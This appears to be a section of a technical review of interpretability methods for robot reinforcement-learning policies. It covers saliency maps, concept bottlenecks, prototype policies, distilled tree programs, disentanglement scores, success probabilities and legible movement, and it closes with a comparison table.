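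It is less clear how much SGQN helps people understand a policy. Bertoin and colleagues call it interpretable by design because it predicts its own saliency map as it acts, with no extra computation. But the predicted map copies one made by guided backpropagation, and Sixt and colleagues found that such maps barely depend on a network's later layers, so even an accurate copy would not be faithful to the network. The masking loss is better evidence because a low value on new images would show that the highlighted pixels are enough for the critic's estimate, though it doesn't directly test the actor.

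In the background tests, SGQN kept about 80% of its reward when nearly everything except the robot and its task objects changed, so its behaviour can't depend very heavily on the scenery. An engineer investigating a failure could reasonably check other causes first. This conclusion comes from changing the scene, though, and would hold equally well without a saliency map.

*ViSaRL* (2024) guides visual reinforcement learning with human saliency, the image regions that people consider important. If training pushes a policy's saliency map towards the regions that people choose, the map will agree with people partly because of the training, so their agreement is little evidence that the map is faithful. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has a related problem, since saliency maps reflect a human idea of how a visual policy should work.

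### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities, such as "microwave door open", through which all the visual information has to pass before it can affect the action. Labels used in training determine what each quantity represents. Levine and colleagues' feature points form a similar bottleneck, but nobody knows in advance what each point will follow.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, used one to choose skills for a real robot. A skill is a short routine such as "close the microwave", which a separate low-level policy carries out. Their method has four stages:

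1. A language model proposes yes-or-no concepts for the task, and the researchers review them.
2. A vision-language model labels every recorded image with the concepts that are true in it.
3. A small layer on top of a fixed image encoder learns to predict those labels, giving each concept a value between 0 and 1.
4. A decision tree learns to choose the expert's skill from the concept values. Each branch compares one concept with a threshold.

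The policy learns from expert skill choices, so this is imitation learning. The vision-language model isn't needed once training is over.

Wen and colleagues measured how far through an episode the policy got before choosing a wrong skill. In a ten-step episode with its first mistake at step 5, the completion rate is 40%. This isn't a physical success rate, because the arm can choose the right skill and still drop the cup. The table shows average completion rates when each method also had information from the previous step:

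| Task | Concepts and a tree | Same concepts and a linear model | Vision-language model asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store fruit and snacks | 94.9% | 100.0% | 43.1% |
| Heat and prepare bread | 84.6% | 79.7% | 68.0% |
| Prepare cola and store milk | 95.1% | 87.3% | 19.6% |
| Brew coffee | 37.1% | 18.2% | 5.5% |

Without the previous step, the tree's completion rate on the bread task fell to 35.7%, because the right skill there depends on what the robot has already done. The trees had at most seven levels, and those with four still did well on most tasks.

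These results don't measure how much the bottleneck reduces performance, because none of the compared methods is an unrestricted network trained on the same skill labels. A general-purpose model that gets only a task description is a weak substitute for one. The low score for coffee could come from poor concepts, or the task could be one that an ordinary network would also fail.

Wen and colleagues also show how to correct a decision. In one bread episode, the tree chose to open the microwave when it should have closed it. The bread was inside, but the value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. When they set the value to 1 by hand, the tree chose correctly. An engineer can therefore trace the mistake to perception and leave the decision rule alone, whereas few explanations of ordinary networks allow such a clear diagnosis.

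The same example can illustrate a problem called leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't mention. A concept layer might output 0.95 for "cup upright" when the next skill is pouring and 0.80 when it is fetching milk, even though the cup is upright both times. A tree that splits at 0.9 will choose the right skill, but a person reading the tree will wrongly think the choice depends on whether the cup is upright.

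One training loss could encourage this. Besides matching the labels, the concept layer learns to help a linear classifier predict the expert's skill, which rewards it for including any useful information. Removing this loss reduced performance only moderately. The layer could also leak without the loss, because the tree can respond to small differences in value. For example, a value of 0.555 would normally round to "yes", so the tree isn't testing exactly whether the bread is in the microwave.

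A simple test would be to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the tree. A large fall in completion rate would suggest that the tree had been using information beyond the named concepts. Rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty about blurry images, which could cause some of the fall, so it would help to repeat the test with correct labels supplied by a person.

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents iTRACE, a system that combines named features with reinforcement learning. iTRACE gives a vision-language model example images and a description of the task, and prompts it to choose the features that matter. In a skiing game, the model chose the positions of the skier, the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's sideways speed. The model then writes code that measures these features from an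 image already divided into objects. Measuring them this way is too slow to do at every training step, so a small image network learns to reproduce the measurements.

The iTRACE policy is a tree trained by reinforcement learning. Each branch tests one feature, and each end point, or leaf, uses a linear formula to compute the action from a few features. Yes-or-no branches provide no gradient for training, so training uses smooth approximations of them. The paper reports that iTRACE matches the performance of policies with ordinary image networks and outperforms a standard neural network given the same features.

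In iTRACE, the features get their meanings before the policy starts to learn. If the image network then stays fixed, training on the reward can't make it encode extra information in them, which removes one source of leakage. For a robot arm, choosing the features might be the harder problem. A vision-language model would probably list the positions of the gripper and the cup, but it could easily miss a property that isn't visible, such as how slippery the cup is.

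### A policy made of ten example states

Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, replace the policy network with a short list of example states, called prototypes, each paired with an action. The policy compares the current state with every prototype and blends their actions, giving more weight to the closest ones:

$$w_i=c_i\,e^{-\tau\lVert s-s_i\rVert^2},\qquad \mu(s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,a_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

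$s_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ is its action, $c_i$ is a learned weight, and $\tau$ sets how quickly influence falls with distance. The 1 in the denominator represents a default action of zero.

If two prototypes have actions of 1 and −0.5 for one joint, and their current weights are 3 and 1, the command is $(3-0.5)/5=0.5$. In a state far from both, the weights might each be 0.01, so the command would be almost zero. An engineer can also take the small weights as a warning that the state is unfamiliar to the policy. The default action for an arm would need some thought. Zero is sensible if it means "stop moving", but an arm controlled by torques might sag under its own weight.

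Only the policy has this simple form, and the critic is still a neural network. The prototypes have to be states the robot visited. Gradient descent can't choose from a list of recorded states, so the algorithm tries random swaps and keeps those that spread the prototypes out without changing the policy too much.

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including four walking and running robots but no arm. The four-legged Ant robot has 28 sensor readings, and the policies for it had these sizes:

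| Policy for the Ant | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| Linear | 232 |
| 10 prototypes | 378 |
| 20 prototypes | 748 |
| 40 prototypes | 1,488 |
| Neural network | 6,544 |

Ten prototypes were enough for the Ant to walk, and 40 clearly outperformed the neural networks. The largest prototype policies outperformed PPO on five of the seven tasks and TRPO, an earlier method related to PPO, on two. The smallest did worse than both on every task. Even with 40 prototypes, a two-legged walker learned only to keep its balance.

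The smallest policies were much easier to inspect. Akrour and colleagues put the robot in each prototype state, applied the matching action for five steps and watched the result. Three of the ten prototypes accounted for most of a one-legged robot's hopping. One pushed off, one rotated the ankle and one handled the landing. But training with so few prototypes from the start didn't produce a successful gait. The other prototypes seem to help the robot learn, even if it hardly uses them afterwards.

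They also trained policies with the same formula but let gradient descent choose the prototypes freely. With an added constraint to keep the robot exploring, at least one of the two gradient-based algorithms earned more reward than the original method on each of the four walking and running robots. But some of the prototypes were impossible poses, with parts of the robot passing through each other, and the researchers couldn't relate the individual actions to the gait. Both kinds of policy had the same form and number of prototypes, so a penalty on either would have been the same for both, despite the difference in readability.

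This method measures distance by adding up squared differences between readings, so on an arm the result would depend on their units. For camera images, pixel-by-pixel distance would mean very little, and Akrour and colleagues leave the search for a better measure to future work.

### Copying a network into a program

A decision tree can also learn by copying a trained network. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called INTERPRETER:

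1. Let the network control the robot, and fit a tree to the states and actions.
2. Let the tree take control, and record which action the network would have chosen in each state that the tree reaches.
3. Add these examples to the data and fit a new tree. After ten trees, keep the one that earns the most reward.
4. Convert that tree into a Python program made of if-else statements.

The second step, from an algorithm called DAgger, teaches the tree to recover from its own mistakes, which the network's attempts rarely show.

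Each branch can test one reading or the difference between two. For a reaching arm, a branch can test whether "gripper position minus target position is below 0", which an engineer can understand immediately. A tree limited to single readings would have to approximate that rule with many thresholds. In the Atari experiments, the trees needed difference tests to match the network's score.

Kohler and colleagues limited the trees to 64 nodes, counting branches and leaves. On eight Atari games, with object coordinates as inputs instead of pixels, the programs matched or outperformed the networks on six and came close on the other two. On simulated robots, they matched the networks for HalfCheetah and a swimming robot but failed to control Walker2D and the one-legged Hopper. Making a program took a few minutes, not counting the time to train the original network.

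A tree with 64 nodes has about 32 leaves, so if each leaf stores a fixed action, the tree can produce only about 32 different movements. This may be enough for a game with a few buttons, but sliding a peg into a hole takes much finer adjustments. A robot arm doing that task would probably need linear formulas at the leaves, as in iTRACE, or a far larger tree.

Akrour and colleagues give two reasons to train a simple policy directly instead of copying a network. First, copying errors accumulate, in the worst case with the square of the task's length, though DAgger reduces this problem. Second, a simple policy may need a different strategy from the network's, such as crawling instead of running, and copying can't discover one. The results for hopping fit this argument, since a policy with ten prototypes, trained by reinforcement learning, could hop and the copied trees couldn't. But the two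 studies used different simulators and kinds of policy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Engineers can also edit a program like this, as Kohler and colleagues did to correct misaligned behaviour in Atari games. Editing gets harder as the program grows. A person could check a program with 64 nodes in about an hour, but one with 10,000 nodes would be practically unreadable.

### Measuring whether units have separate jobs

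Researchers who keep a neural network can try to measure how easy it is to understand. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) assume that a network is easier to understand if each unit handles one kind of situation, a property they call disentanglement.

There is no ready-made list of the situations that matter to a policy, so they extract one. For each unit, they fit a decision tree that predicts the unit's activity from the state of the robot. Each path through the tree describes a situation, such as "the joint is left of upright and swinging right". They then use mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reveals about whether the robot is in a given situation. Apart from a correction for overlapping situations, their main score is

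$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{\text{best}};P_k)-I(z_{\text{second}};P_k)}{H(P_k)},$$

where $P_k$ is one of $K$ situations and $H(P_k)$ is the uncertainty about whether it applies. $z_{\text{best}}$ and $z_{\text{second}}$ are the two units that reveal most about it. If a situation applies half the time, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If one unit reveals 0.8 bits and the next reveals 0.3, the gap is 0.5.

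Wang and colleagues compared six network designs on a simulated pendulum, HalfCheetah and a simulated car, but not on a robot arm. They used PPO for the first two tasks and imitation for the car. A sparse design called a neural circuit policy had the largest gap in each task. On HalfCheetah, its gap was 0.216, compared with 0.145 to 0.188 for the others. It also had the highest average reward on that task, 5,823 compared with 5,187 for an ordinary fully connected network, so readability did not obviously reduce performance.

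To check that the gap measures something useful, Wang and colleagues compared it with the number and length of the tree's paths. Earlier research had linked explanation size to how quickly people respond and how satisfied they are. The rank correlations were between 0.42 and 0.51 for the pendulum and HalfCheetah, and between 0.66 and 0.77 for the car. But the gap and the path measures come from the same trees, so they could correlate to some degree even if neither had much to do with human understanding.

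The researchers also tried to infer from a unit's activity what situation it represents, but the results suggest caution. Even with the best design for each task, only 59% of the inferred rules were true of the actual state on HalfCheetah, and 47% on the pendulum.

The gap also penalises redundancy. If two units track a grasp perfectly, the gap for grasping is zero, even though either unit would be easy to read. If the gap were used as a training penalty, a network could also score well by dedicating one unit to each situation while computing its movements from other units. An ablation would reveal this even if the score did not.

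### Learning the probability of success

An agent can also learn to predict how likely it is to succeed. Cruz and colleagues proposed this in *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) so that a robot could justify an action to someone who knows nothing about $Q$-values. "I turned left because that gives me a 90% chance of finishing" is easier to understand than a $Q$-value of −11.

They describe three ways to get the probability. The first stores the robot's past steps and counts how many belonged to successful attempts. The second learns a table of probabilities during training, alongside the policy. An update of this kind has the form

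$$\mathbb P(s,a)\leftarrow\mathbb P(s,a)+\alpha\big[\varphi+\mathbb P(s',a')-\mathbb P(s,a)\big],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\varphi$ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. After the last step, there is no next probability to add. If the current estimate is 0.5, the next one is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.54. The third way converts the $Q$-values into a probability with a formula, so it needs no extra memory.

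*Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) uses the same three methods and notes that a function approximator, such as a neural network, can replace the table. A robot arm would need such an approximator because its joint angles can take too many values to list.

Cruz and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated robot tasks and planned a user study to see whether the success probabilities improve trust. Engineers can check these probabilities by testing whether actions rated at 90% succeed about nine times in ten.

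Even an accurate success probability may not explain an action, because the policy doesn't use it to choose. Suppose a fast movement succeeds 80% of the time and a slow one 95% of the time. If the reward penalizes time heavily, the robot will choose the fast movement, and "because it has an 80% chance of success" will be a poor explanation. The probability also doesn't show which inputs or internal features led to the choice. It is more useful for deciding whether to let the arm continue, much like the progress probe that Bhardwaj and colleagues built for π0.5.

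### Legible movement

A legible movement makes the robot's intention obvious to someone watching. If two mugs stand side by side, an arm can reach straight ahead and turn at the last moment, or it can curve towards its target mug from the start. The second path may be longer, but a person can tell much sooner which mug the arm will take.

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, add this preference to a set of trained policies. They adjust the value of each action to

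$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\alpha\log P(\pi_R\mid s,a),$$

where $P(\pi_R\mid s,a)$ is the probability that an observer who sees the action will identify the correct policy, $\pi_R$. The weight $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ in a penalty.

In the example of the two mugs, suppose the straight movement has a value of −10 and a probability of 0.5, so the observer can't tell which mug the arm is reaching for. The curved movement has a value of −10.3 and a probability of 0.9. With $\alpha=1$, the adjusted values are −10.69 for the straight movement and −10.41 for the curved one, so the arm takes the curved path.

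Persiani and Hellström tried this on a small grid with three goals. Under the original policies, the agent often walked along a wall that led towards more than one goal, while under the legible ones it chose a wall or a path that ruled out the other goals. They also used it with a neural network that steered an agent through coloured tunnels. In both experiments the observer was a model that shared the agent's $Q$-values, so the results don't show whether people would recognise the agent's intention.

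Legibility is a property of the movement, and the network that produces it remains as opaque as before. An arm that mistakes a red cube for a red ball could still move legibly towards the cube. A person would see the mistake coming and might stop the arm in time, but would not learn why it happened. Conversely, a 64-node program could be easy to read and still produce movements that surprise people nearby.

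### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it constrains | Tested on an arm? | Cost | Check of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN (Bertoin and colleagues) | Which pixels affect the critic | Not in the main tests | Average reward rose | New backgrounds test the policy; the researchers judged the maps by eye |
| ConceptTree (Wen and colleagues) | What information reaches the choice of skill | Yes, on real-robot episodes | Unknown without an unrestricted network trained on the same labels | One corrected concept changed the decision |
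| Prototype policies (Akrour and colleagues) | The policy's form and its example states | No | The smallest policies lost reward on all seven tasks | The prototypes are the policy; researchers judged readability from animations |
| Tree programs (Kohler and colleagues) | The policy's form and size | No | Little or none on most tasks; failure on Walker2D and Hopper | The program is the policy |
| Disentanglement score (Wang and colleagues) | Nothing; it compares finished networks | No | No clear loss for the best-scoring design | At most 59% of inferred rules were true on HalfCheetah |
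| Success probability (*Explainable robotic systems*) | Nothing; it adds a prediction | Two simulated robot tasks | Extra memory for two of the three versions | Predictions can be compared with outcomes, but don't explain the choice |
| Legible movement (Persiani and Hellström) | The visible behaviour | No | Some less efficient actions | None, since it doesn't explain the network |
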